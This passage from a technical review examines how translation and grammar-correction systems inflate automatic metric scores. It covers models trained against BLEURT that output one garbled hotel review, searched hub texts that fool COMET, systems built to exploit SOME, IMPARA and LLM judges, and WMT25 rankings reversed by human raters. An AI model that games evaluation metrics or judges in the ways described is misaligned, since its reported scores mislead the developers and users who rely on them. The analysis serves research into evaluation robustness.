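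A second metric was more helpful in the temperature experiment, where COMET and the raters both favoured the lower temperature for three language pairs. For English–Chinese, however, both BLEURT and COMET scores rose at the higher temperature, while raters judged the translations worse, with the human penalty increasing from 3.61 to 4.40. A second neural metric can therefore detect some inflation, but a higher score from it isn't enough to show that quality improved.

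The most extreme failure was in Icelandic, in which Qwen2.5 is weak. Tan and colleagues found that many of the selected translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. All the neural metrics still rose steadily as the candidate pool grew, but BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest.

Formulas such as BLEU don't share the neural metrics' training, but they penalise good wording that isn't in the reference. In the 2021 English–German test, MBR decoding lowered BLEU from 34.3 to 25.4 and chrF from 62.5 to 57.7, yet raters preferred the result. The Gemini translations' chrF fell by a similar amount, but their human ratings didn't improve overall. A fall in chrF therefore doesn't show whether translations got better or worse.

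Recent work still relies on other metrics as a check. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) reports that QE re-ranking improves BLEURT-20 scores, but BLEURT-20 is also a learned metric, so part of the gain could be inflation. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) measures general quality by averaging the standardised scores of every metric except the utility metric. This is safer than relying on one metric, but the average will still be too high if several of the remaining metrics share the utility metric's bias.

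### Combining metrics by average rank

Kovacs and colleagues reduced the problem by using several metrics together to choose each translation. In one kind of ensemble, they ranked all the candidates for a sentence by each metric and chose the candidate with the best average rank. Using ranks avoids having to combine scores on different scales, such as MetricX, where lower is better, and chrF, where higher is better.

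Averaging ranks also limits the influence of any one metric. Suppose four metrics rank 128 candidates. One candidate comes first under one metric and 100th under the other three, so its average rank is about 75. Another comes tenth under all four, so it wins with an average of 10. However high the first candidate scored on the metric that favored it, that score counts only as a first place. This gives some protection against the rare, very large biases that made selection nearly useless in the earlier model.

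The automatic scores show how the choices changed:

| Translations chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX alone | 0.656 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| One rank-averaging ensemble | 1.09 | 85.2 | 57.4 |

The ensemble kept just over half of the MetricX gain and nearly all of the XCOMET-XXL gain, and chrF no longer fell. These scores alone don't show that the translations were better, but the human evaluation also favoured ensembles over a single utility metric. A single metric is a weaker baseline than it may seem, though, because single metrics had generally failed to improve on greedy decoding.

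Averaging metrics works because errors specific to one metric partly cancel out, while real quality raises a candidate's rank under all of them. In the selection model, averaging four equally good metrics with independent biases would raise the quality gain from 1.8 to 2.2. If the biases have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the gain is only about 2.0, and adding more such metrics could never raise it above 2.05. A formula such as chrF may therefore be useful in an ensemble because its mistakes differ from those of neural metrics, even if it agrees less well with human raters.

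Choosing translations with an ensemble also makes automatic evaluation harder. The ensemble's own metrics can't provide a fair evaluation because they were used to choose the translations, and any neural metric outside the ensemble may still share their biases.

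## Training and searching against a metric

Re-ranking can only return a translation that the model already produces. Training on a metric removes that limit because it changes what the model produces. A kind of output that the metric overrates may be rare at first but become the model's usual output. Researchers can also search directly for the highest-scoring text, whether or not any translation model would produce it.

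### Minimum risk training

A translation model normally learns by raising the probability of human translations, one word at a time. Minimum risk training is an optional second stage. The model generates several candidate translations of each training sentence, a metric scores them, and training shifts probability towards the candidates with better scores. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat y \in C(x)} P(\hat y \mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y, y)$$

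where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for a source, $y$ for its reference, and $C(x)$ for the candidates. The loss $\Delta$ is low when the metric score is high. If two candidates have losses of 0.4 and 0.2 and probabilities of 70% and 30%, the risk is 0.34. Making them equally probable lowers it to 0.30. The updated model then generates new candidates, so each round builds on whatever the previous one favoured.

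The formula needs only a score, so any metric can supply the loss. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this to look for flaws in metrics. They trained small translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, then continued training on one metric at a time, with 12 candidates per sentence. The table shows the English–German results at the point where the score on the training metric was highest.

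| Trained on | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7% | −39.1% | −4.3% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

BERTScore compares the vectors of the words in the output and the reference, while BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text. A fall of more than 100% means the score went from positive to negative. The percentages depend on where each metric's zero lies, so they cannot be compared between columns. A BLEU score of zero, however, is unambiguous.

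For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model trained on BLEURT produced the same garbled German review praising a hotel's location and helpful staff instead of a translation. For another 386, it produced the same review with one capital letter changed. BLEURT gave this review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a sentence a universal translation. Caglayan (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, had already reported that some metrics give surprisingly high scores to one sentence repeated for a whole test set. In the BLEURT experiment, the model learned to produce such a sentence through a standard training method, without anyone looking for one.

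Yan and colleagues suggest two causes, the first of which is uneven training data. The English–German training text contains many similar hotel reviews, so the translation model could easily learn to produce one. BLEURT's training data also come from translation corpora, with many artificial examples added, which may have led it to score such sentences too highly. But Yan and colleagues did not show that the reviews are in BLEURT's data, and training against BLEURT also went badly wrong for English–Chinese, which used a different corpus. The reviews are therefore a better explanation for why the model produced this particular sentence than for why BLEURT overrates it.

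The other cause is how a metric computes its score. Because BARTScore relies on probability, it gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate. In the German–English experiment, the model trained on BARTScore learned to output "Mallorca!" over and over.

Two remedies prevented the collapse. One mixes the ordinary word-by-word loss back into the training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

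The second term penalises the model for giving the reference's words a low probability, as a model that always outputs hotel reviews must do. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the learned metrics rose. The other remedy trains on two metrics together, such as BLEURT and BERTScore. Yan and colleagues measured repetition by the entropy of the outputs. With BLEURT alone it was 6.58 bits, the same as if the model used about 96 sentences equally often. With two metrics it was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so the repetition had disappeared. They did not have people rate the translations, so the improvements in the learned metrics could still be partly score inflation.

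### A universal translation for COMET

Yan and colleagues concluded that COMET and UniTE might be more robust, because training on them didn't cause a collapse. But COMET's score peaked after 550 training steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT. The training may simply have failed to find a universal translation for COMET.

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, found a hub text by direct search. COMET works on sentence vectors, so they first looked for a vector that would score well against all the sources and references in the 2023 WMT test set. A second model converted this vector into 1,024 possible texts, and they kept the best one. They then replaced its tokens one at a time, each time choosing the token that raised the average score most, until no replacement helped.

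COMET-22 scored the result on the 2024 WMT sentences. For comparison, M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters, translated each sentence separately.

| Output | COMET, English–Japanese | chrF, English–Japanese | COMET, English–German | chrF, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 translations | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| One text, before token substitution | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
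| One text, after token substitution | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

The final Japanese text is a jumble of phrases, symbols and a Czech word. It would rank above a working translation system on COMET alone, but its chrF score makes the problem obvious. M2M100 is a fairly weak system, though, and the margin for German is small. The middle row is also worrying. The Japanese text at that stage was an ordinary-looking sentence unrelated to the sources, yet it scored only 10 points below real translations.

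The original vector scored 91.1 for Japanese and 97.1 for German. No known text produces exactly that vector, so COMET is protected partly because such a text is hard to find. A better search method might find texts with higher scores.

### Systems built to exploit correction metrics

The system that answers every input with *The weather is mild.* came from a similar but much simpler search. Goto and colleagues scored 1,157,370 corrected sentences from a training set with SOME's grammaticality and fluency models, without using the source sentences, and kept the one with the highest score. The system averaged 1.013 on SOME, compared with 0.846 for T5-11B, the best of ten real correction systems.

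For the input *You will be interesting in this job?*, the weather sentence scored 1.031 for grammaticality, 1.012 for fluency and 0.431 for meaning preservation:

$$0.55 \times 1.031 + 0.43 \times 1.012 + 0.02 \times 0.431 = 1.011$$

The total can exceed 1 because nothing caps the models' predictions. Meaning has so little weight that its low score hardly affects the total. If T5-11B scored a perfect 1 for meaning, and grammaticality and fluency kept their relative weights, the two systems would tie only if meaning had a weight of about 0.24, twelve times its actual weight. Raising the weight wouldn't solve the whole problem, because 0.431 is itself a generous meaning score for a remark about the weather in reply to a question about a job.

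Scribendi Score and IMPARA have similarity filters, so Goto and colleagues had to find outputs that would pass them. For Scribendi Score, their system replaces one word with another that lowers the perplexity, trying each word in order until a replacement works. The system changed the question about the job to *What will be interesting in this job?*, which lowered the perplexity from 225 to 222 but corrected no errors. Over 4,384 sentences it scored 4,179, nearly one point per sentence, while the best real system scored 2,200. Real systems are at a disadvantage because they get no points for leaving a correct sentence unchanged.

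For IMPARA, the system searches about 3.6 million sentences for the 256 whose vectors are most similar to the source's, and outputs the one with the best IMPARA score. For the same source as before, it output *I hope it will be a suitable job for me*, which had a similarity of 0.902, just above the cut-off of 0.9. The system averaged 0.911 on IMPARA, compared with 0.763 for the best real system.

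Goto and colleagues also built a system to exploit LLM judges, and it ranked first under five of the six judge set-ups they tested.

### Whether combining metrics stops them

Goto and colleagues propose combining several metrics by average rank as a short-term defence. They argue that each exploiting system usually fools only one metric and report that the combination effectively ranks these systems lower. They tested it in two ways. The absolute setting averages or adds up sentence scores and combines SOME, IMPARA and Scribendi Score. The relative setting uses TrueSkill and combines those three with the six LLM-judge set-ups. These were the exploiting systems' places among all 14 systems:

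| System built to exploit | Absolute setting | Relative setting |
|---|---|---|
| SOME | joint 10th | 14th |
| Scribendi Score | 9th | 13th |
| IMPARA | 5th | 12th |
| LLM judges | 14th | 6th |

No exploiting system came first, so the combination helped. But the system built for IMPARA still beat six of the ten real systems in the absolute setting, and the one built for LLM judges beat five in the relative setting. Even the weather system ranked above two real correctors, GECToR-2024 and EditScorer, in the absolute setting.

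The failures occurred because outputs that exploit one metric can also score well on others. The sentences chosen for IMPARA are fluent and correct, so they also score well on SOME, where their average of 0.857 was higher than any real system's. The system that used them came first on IMPARA, second on SOME and twelfth on Scribendi Score, for an average rank of 5. In the relative setting, two-thirds of the metrics were LLM judges with much the same weakness, so exploiting it was enough for sixth place.

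Goto and colleagues built each system to exploit one kind of metric. A system built to maximise the average rank would presumably do better, but they did not test one.

### Drift in good-faith training

A person reading the outputs would spot the weather system at once. Its success shows that a leaderboard without human checks is easy to cheat, but not that SOME misranks honest systems. A more relevant case for ordinary rankings is when developers train on a metric to get good translations. Training can then push a system towards the metric's biases while its outputs still look normal.

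Training against a learned metric can improve translations. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used BLEURT scores to train models that translate into English. For Japanese, BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8, but workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk tended to find that the BLEURT-trained models conveyed the source's meaning better than the baselines did. These models' only advantage on every dataset was that they left out less of the content. The test used 50 comparisons per pair of models, which was too few to detect modest differences.

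Training on a QE metric is riskier because the metric scores a translation without comparing it to a correct one. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) found that minimum risk training on a QE version of COMET raised the reward while translation quality declined. The same thing happened in most cases when a model was fine-tuned on its own highest-scoring outputs, using either COMET or UniTE without references. Neither metric had caused a collapse in Yan and colleagues' experiments, where both used references.

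In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to translate between many languages without using human translations. The model wrote eight translations of each source, and training made those that scored above the group's average reward more probable. At first the only reward was the QE version of MetricX. Liu and colleagues then added a check that the output was in the right language, and finally a score for how well the words of the source and translation matched.

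| Reward | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The last two columns are averages for translation from seven languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU for multilingual comparisons. Outputs in the wrong language received the lowest possible XCOMET score. References averaged 62 tokens.

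MetricX didn't detect which language a translation was in, so the model could ignore the requested language without being penalized. In a preliminary experiment, a smaller model exploited a different flaw by learning to write every translation twice, so that the second copy would serve as MetricX's optional reference.

Both failures are easy to notice, but the third row of the table shows a less obvious case. With the language check in place, XCOMET rose by 5 points while spBLEU fell by more than 3. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to translations with unnecessary additions, though the original model's outputs were longer still. No one rated these translations by hand, but a developer relying only on XCOMET would have chosen this version over the final one.

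People who compared the final version with the original model preferred the new translations in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani–Portuguese and 51% for English–Kannada. They preferred the old ones in 24% and 10%, respectively. Training on a flawed metric can therefore improve translations if other checks prevent the model from exploiting the metric's worst flaws.

In grammar correction, the only recent evidence comes from automatic judges. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, trained a reward model on SEEDA's human preferences and used it to guide a correction model without retraining that model. At each step, the system picks the continuation that maximises

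$$\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \beta \exp\big(R(x, y_{\le t})\big)$$

Here $P$ is the correction model's probability for the next piece of text $y_t$, and $R$ is the reward for the correction so far. Because of the exponential, a small increase in the reward can have a large effect. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Wu and colleagues used, a continuation with a reward of 3.5 can beat one with a reward of 3.0 even if its probability is several hundred times lower.

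Their best variant raised the average reward from 3.02 to 3.53, and GPT-5 preferred its corrections to the original model's in 64% of comparisons. GPT-5 is independent of the reward model, but both agree closely with the same SEEDA rankings, which cover only ordinary corrections. Neither result shows whether people would prefer the new corrections.

### A reversed ranking in TranslateGemma

Google's TranslateGemma models provide a test with professional raters. Google first fine-tuned its general-purpose Gemma 3 models on translations, many of which it had selected with MetricX from 128 samples. It then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase a reward. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) lists five rewards for this stage: the QE version of MetricX, a model that marks MQM errors, chrF, a judge of natural wording and a general reward model.

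For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average MetricX penalty fell from 4.04 to 3.09, with a drop in all 55 language pairs tested. Human raters scored ten language pairs under MQM and found clear improvements in seven, including a drop from 4.7 to 3.1 for English–Marathi. The two pairs with German as the target showed no improvement, although the MetricX penalty for English–German had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19. For Japanese–English, the MQM penalty rose from 11.6 to 13.4. Google traced this to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common.

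That pattern would be expected if the rewards gave names too little weight, a weakness that Amrhein and Sennrich found in older versions of COMET. But no one has published a test of how much weight these rewards give to names. Also, the human evaluation compares the finished models with Gemma 3, so the problem could have come from the fine-tuning rather than the reinforcement learning.

The smaller TranslateGemma model, with 12 billion parameters, shows a larger effect on rankings. Its average MetricX penalty is 3.60, better than the 4.04 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and it also leads on COMET-22, by 83.5 to 83.1. On this evidence, the report states that the smaller model surpasses the larger one. The human ratings mostly disagree. The table covers the seven language pairs that have both kinds of score, and lower is better throughout:

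| Language pair | MetricX, Gemma 3 27B | MetricX, TranslateGemma 12B | Human, Gemma 3 27B | Human, TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.60 | 2.17 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| English–Marathi | 4.11 | 3.47 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| English–Swahili | 5.92 | 5.36 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| English–Korean | 3.43 | 2.97 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| English–German | 1.63 | 1.36 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| English–Chinese | 2.47 | 2.07 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
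| English–Serbian | 3.75 | 2.68 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

MetricX ranks the smaller model first in every row, but the raters ranked it first in only two. The raters also scored it worse in the three pairs that have no MetricX figures. The two evaluations used different texts, which could explain some of the disagreement. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because every reversal favours the smaller model, which its developers had trained on MetricX.

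## Automatic and human rankings in shared tasks and benchmarks

TranslateGemma's reversed ranking involved models from a single developer. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, allows a wider comparison because many teams translate the same texts and the organisers rank the results with both metrics and human raters. Research groups and companies submitted 36 of the 60 systems in its 2025 general translation task, and the organisers added the other 24, mostly by prompting large language models. Annotators rated a selection of these systems in 16 language pairs, using ESA for 14 and MQM for two.

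### How AutoRank combines metrics

People can't rate every system in every language, so the organisers first rank them automatically. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe the method, called AutoRank. It normally combines five scores:

- CometKiwi-XL, a QE metric
- XCOMET-XL and MetricX-24, two learned metrics that also use a reference
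- GPT-4.1 and Command A, two LLM judges that follow a prompt called GEMBA-ESA and see no reference

Each metric scores every paragraph, and a system's score $x_s^{(m)}$ on metric $m$ is the average. Since the metrics use different scales, AutoRank converts each score to

$$z_s^{(m)} = \frac{x_s^{(m)} - \text{median}^{(m)}}{\text{max}^{(m)} - Q_{25}^{(m)}}$$

where the median, the maximum and the 25th percentile $Q_{25}$ are taken over all systems in that language pair. It then averages the five values with equal weight to get $\bar z_s$, and stretches the result so that the best of $N$ systems gets 1 and the worst gets $N$:

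$$\text{AutoRank}_s = 1 + (N-1)\,\frac{\bar z_{\max} - \bar z_s}{\bar z_{\max} - \bar z_{\min}}$$

Using the 25th percentile keeps one very poor system from compressing the gaps between the others. But the scale still depends on the maximum, so a system that sets the maximum by inflating its score on one metric shrinks the gaps between all the other systems on that metric.

The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate. They took the eight highest-ranked "constrained" systems (open models with at most 20 billion parameters), then added the highest-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18. Every other system's AutoRank position became its official result.

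### Two automatic winners

At WMT24, Unbabel-Tower70B came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking but not in the human evaluation. The organisers suspected that COMET had been used both to select its outputs and to rank them. The next year they used a broader set of metrics, but Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, came first in the automatic ranking in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri, and again the human evaluation did not match.

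AutoRank therefore placed it first in 15 of the 16 pairs that people rated. The raters put it level with the best entry in only two of those 15, English–Italian and English–Korean, and scored Gemini 2.5 Pro higher than it in 13. The table shows average ESA scores for eight pairs. A rank such as 2–4 covers the places that the raters' scores can't statistically separate, and the ranking includes the human translation.

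| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2–4 |
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English–Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 11–16 |

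Shy-hunyuan-MT's second place in Czech and Russian is an excellent result for such a small model, and raters also found it the best constrained system in ten language pairs. AutoRank's high score for it was therefore justified, but its ranking relative to the very best systems was wrong, and badly wrong in a few languages.

The system's training offers an explanation. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, first fine-tuned their model on translations, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

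$$r = 0.2\,\text{BLEU} + 0.4\,\text{XCOMET} + 0.4\,\text{DeepSeek}$$

where the last term is a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3. Afterwards, the model wrote five candidate translations of each source at different sampling temperatures. A second model, trained on the same reward, chose one of them or combined them into a new translation.

According to Kocmi and colleagues, the reward used the XXL version of XCOMET and a DeepSeek score obtained with the GEMBA prompt. Three of AutoRank's five scores closely resemble parts of this reward, though none is identical. One comes from a smaller XCOMET, and the other two come from different language models given the same type of prompt. Using different versions of a metric for training and evaluation evidently gave little protection. The organisers also saw other systems rank high in the automatic evaluation but lower in the human one, and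 at least some of those had used metrics in training or re-ranking.

A separate test of CometKiwi also suggests inflation. CometKiwi gave the organisers' human reference translations an average score of 0.55. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored between 0.577 and 0.720 in the 13 rated language pairs with a published CometKiwi score, yet raters preferred the human translation in six of them. The comparison is rough because the 0.55 average isn't broken down by language.

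Zheng and colleagues nevertheless interpret their high scores from the GPT-4.1 judge as a sign that the translations "align well with human preferences", but their paper reports only automatic scores.

### English to Egyptian Arabic

The largest disagreement was for Egyptian Arabic. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) lists the scores on each metric for all 37 systems in this pair. The scaled values below come from applying AutoRank's formula to those scores. MetricX scores are negative error totals, so a value closer to zero is better.

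| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy, scaled | Gemini, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| **Average** | | | **0.62** | **0.32** |
| **Human raters** | **3.2** | **60.6** | | |

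Both judges scored Gemini higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT, but all three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, and by much wider margins. Its combined lead on the metrics was about four times Gemini's combined lead on the judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT's final AutoRank was 1.0, and Gemini's was 5.6.

Raters scored GPT-4.1 above Gemini. They gave it 77.0 and Command A 74.0, close to the human translation's 78.5. Nine of the 18 machine systems scored below 4, including the four that AutoRank had placed highest. The Spearman correlation between AutoRank and the human scores of these 18 systems is −0.27, compared with 0.80 for English–Czech. Both correlations would probably be higher if people had also rated the weakest systems, because those are the easiest to rank correctly.

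According to Kocmi and colleagues, a likely cause is that systems tended to translate into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language shared across Arab countries, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task asked for. QE metrics would probably miss this error because they normally receive no label for the target language. The prompt for the LLM judges does name the language, which may be why the judges at least ranked these two systems in the right order.

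Even so, the GPT-4.1 judge separated the two systems by only 9.5 points, while the raters separated them by 57. If the wrong variety of Arabic accounts for most of that gap, the judge gave the error perhaps a sixth of the weight that the raters did. But the raters' weighting was extreme. Many Egyptians read formal Arabic every day, and a score of 3 out of 100 suggests that the three raters treated the wrong variety as a failed task, however good the wording. Their scores on a shared set of texts correlated at 0.96, the highest agreement for any language pair, as expected if a single yes-or-no feature decided most scores. Raters who judged only whether an Egyptian could understand the text might have agreed with the metrics much more.

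This pair also shows how a biased metric can keep a good system from being rated by humans. Raters placed Command A second among the machine translations, but its AutoRank position, 8.3, was the worst of any unconstrained system selected for human evaluation. The next unconstrained system, at 8.4, was excluded. If Command A's automatic score had been slightly worse, the official results would have ranked it by AutoRank alone.

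Bhojpuri was the only language pair in which Shy-hunyuan-MT did not come first. The organisers did not trust the learned metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so AutoRank used only chrF++, a simple formula, for those languages. In Bhojpuri, chrF++ placed Shy-hunyuan-MT 21st of 35 systems, and raters also found that it had failed completely, giving it 1.7 compared with 94.9 for Gemini. But chrF++ isn't a dependable safeguard, because it also put Shy-hunyuan-MT first for Maasai, where hardly any translations were usable and raters gave it 4.8 and Gemini 9.8.

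### Two versions of Command A

Comparing Shy-hunyuan-MT with Gemini can't show how much of the disagreement is due to optimisation. The two differ in size, training data and method, and Gemini generated reasoning before its answer. A small model might be worse at Icelandic, and the metrics might have failed to detect its errors even if its training had not used XCOMET.

WMT25 provided a better comparison. The organisers prompted Command A, Cohere's 111-billion-parameter general model, and Cohere entered CommandA-WMT, which it had built from the same model with preference training, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. Raters scored both in eight language pairs. Lower AutoRanks and higher human scores are better, including for Korean, where the human scores are MQM penalties written as negative numbers.

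| Language pair | AutoRank, original | AutoRank, WMT version | Human, original | Human, WMT version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| English–Maasai | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
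| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all eight pairs. The raters' rank ranges clearly improved in the first three, showed no clear difference in the next three, and clearly worsened in the last two. For Egyptian Arabic, the human score fell by more than half while the automatic rank improved considerably. The WMT version may have drifted towards formal Arabic, which the metrics would not have penalised.

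The two versions still differ in several ways, so the table can't separate the effect of MBR decoding from that of the preference training or the reasoning. It does rule out differences between base models as the explanation. It also suggests that the same kind of optimisation can help in one language and do harm in another, and that the automatic scores don't distinguish the two cases.

The Arabic result is unusual in having a visible cause. ESA annotations don't include the type of error, so the published results don't show why Shy-hunyuan-MT fell to eighth place or lower in Japanese but stayed second in Czech. For most disagreements at WMT25, nobody has identified a class of error that the metrics underweight.

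### Systematic errors by the raters

Human rankings can also give errors the wrong weight. Serbian uses the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and readers switch easily between them. The task asked for Cyrillic, but some systems wrote mostly in Latin script, and UvA-MT used it for 96% of its words. Some raters marked every word of such a translation as an error and others barely penalized it, so scores for affected segments ranged from 10 to 90.

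A researcher with translation experience then re-annotated 40 of the Serbian documents. The official annotation had marked 76.6% of UvA-MT's words in those documents as errors, and the new one marked 14.7%. The new annotation also moved GPT-4.1 from first to fourth among the nine translations checked, behind Gemini, the human translation and Shy-hunyuan-MT. The new ranking may not be better, because it relied on one annotator and a small sample. But the change shows that the order near the top can depend on who rates the translations as well as on the choice of metric.

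In a later experiment, reported in *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of a translation's ten scores averaged 15.6 points. When the team ran its own LLM judge, TransRubric, ten times on each translation, the average was 3.3 points. The judge's scores therefore varied less, but a judge that underweights some kind of error will do so in all ten runs.

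### Human evaluation for every system at WMT26

For 2026, the organisers changed the rules so that people would evaluate all systems, with no preselection by automatic metrics (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). The published rules (WMT, 2026) make an exception for obviously broken systems and allow the organisers to drop the worst unconstrained systems if too many teams enter. The rules also exclude a preliminary automatic ranking, so no team can advertise a first place that human raters later overturn.

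To make this feasible, the organisers planned "dynamic sampling", which allocates the raters' time during the evaluation. For instance, if two systems are clearly far apart after 50 paragraphs, further ratings are more useful on a pair that is still close. They also planned contrastive evaluation, in which raters judge several translations of a text together. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

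The new human scores also made it possible to test the metrics. *Hy-MT3* reproduces official results for eight translation directions. The segment-level figure measures how well a metric's score differences between translations match those of the raters. The system-level figure measures how well the metric and the raters agree on which of two systems is better and how clear the difference is.

| Metric | Segment level | System level |
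|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

COMET-22 is slightly better than chrF at comparing individual translations but worse at ranking systems. A systematic tendency to overrate some systems could explain this, but random errors can't. The two metrics that do worst at the system level are XCOMET-XXL, which was part of Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward, and a QE metric of the kind developers use for re-ranking. Both rank systems less accurately than formulas that count matching characters or words.

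This reverses the usual finding. In their preliminary ranking a year earlier, Kocmi and colleagues wrote that chrF++ had repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgments. One plausible reason for the change is optimisation against learned metrics. Another is that the new rules encouraged translators to produce references by correcting machine output. Such references share wording with machine translations, which could help chrF and spBLEU. A third is that the test texts were longer than the sentences on which many learned metrics were trained.

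The LLM judge did best at both levels, though LLM judges have their own problems with human translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the WMT26 systems with an automatic evaluator that makes several passes over each text to find errors. Human translations made by correcting machine output had the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may really be more polished, or the evaluator may favour machine-like wording, which corrected translations largely keep. The paper leaves this question to the human evaluation.

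Outside shared tasks, many developers publish rankings without human ratings, so the choice of judge can determine which system ranks first. *Hy-MT3* compares dozens of systems on a group of translation benchmarks using two LLM-based metrics. TransRubric, which averages the scores of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model, ranks the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first with 94.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 fourth with 91.8. GEMBA, run with an open OpenAI model, ranks Claude first with 83.3 and DeepSeek fourth with 82.7. DeepSeek may favour its own translations when it acts as a judge, but nobody rated these outputs by hand, so it is impossible to tell which ranking is closer to human judgement.

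### Correction systems on SEEDA

Grammatical error correction has no yearly human evaluation like WMT's. For a long time, researchers tested metrics against human rankings of twelve systems from a 2014 competition. Kobayashi and colleagues built SEEDA partly because those systems were out of date. It covers twelve newer systems, including large language models, and two sets of human corrections, one with only the necessary changes and one rewritten freely for fluency.

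Most metrics agreed less with human raters on the newer systems than on the older ones. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that traditional metrics judge fluent corrections with many edits poorly. The raters ranked the fluent human rewrites and GPT-3.5 highest, and both change far more of a sentence than an ordinary correction system does.

ERRANT's formula shows why these outputs score low. In the earlier example, a system made four edits, three of which matched the reference's six, and scored 0.68. Suppose another system makes the same three matching edits and seven more that improve the style. Its recall is unchanged, but its precision falls from 0.75 to 0.3, which lowers the score to 0.33. The seven extra edits count as errors even if every reader would welcome them. Learned metrics such as SOME don't have this particular problem because they use no reference.

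This failure differs from the one at WMT25 because nobody had trained GPT-3.5 to score well on ERRANT. The metric's weights suited systems that made a few careful edits, but they stopped working when a new type of system appeared, as in extremal Goodhart.

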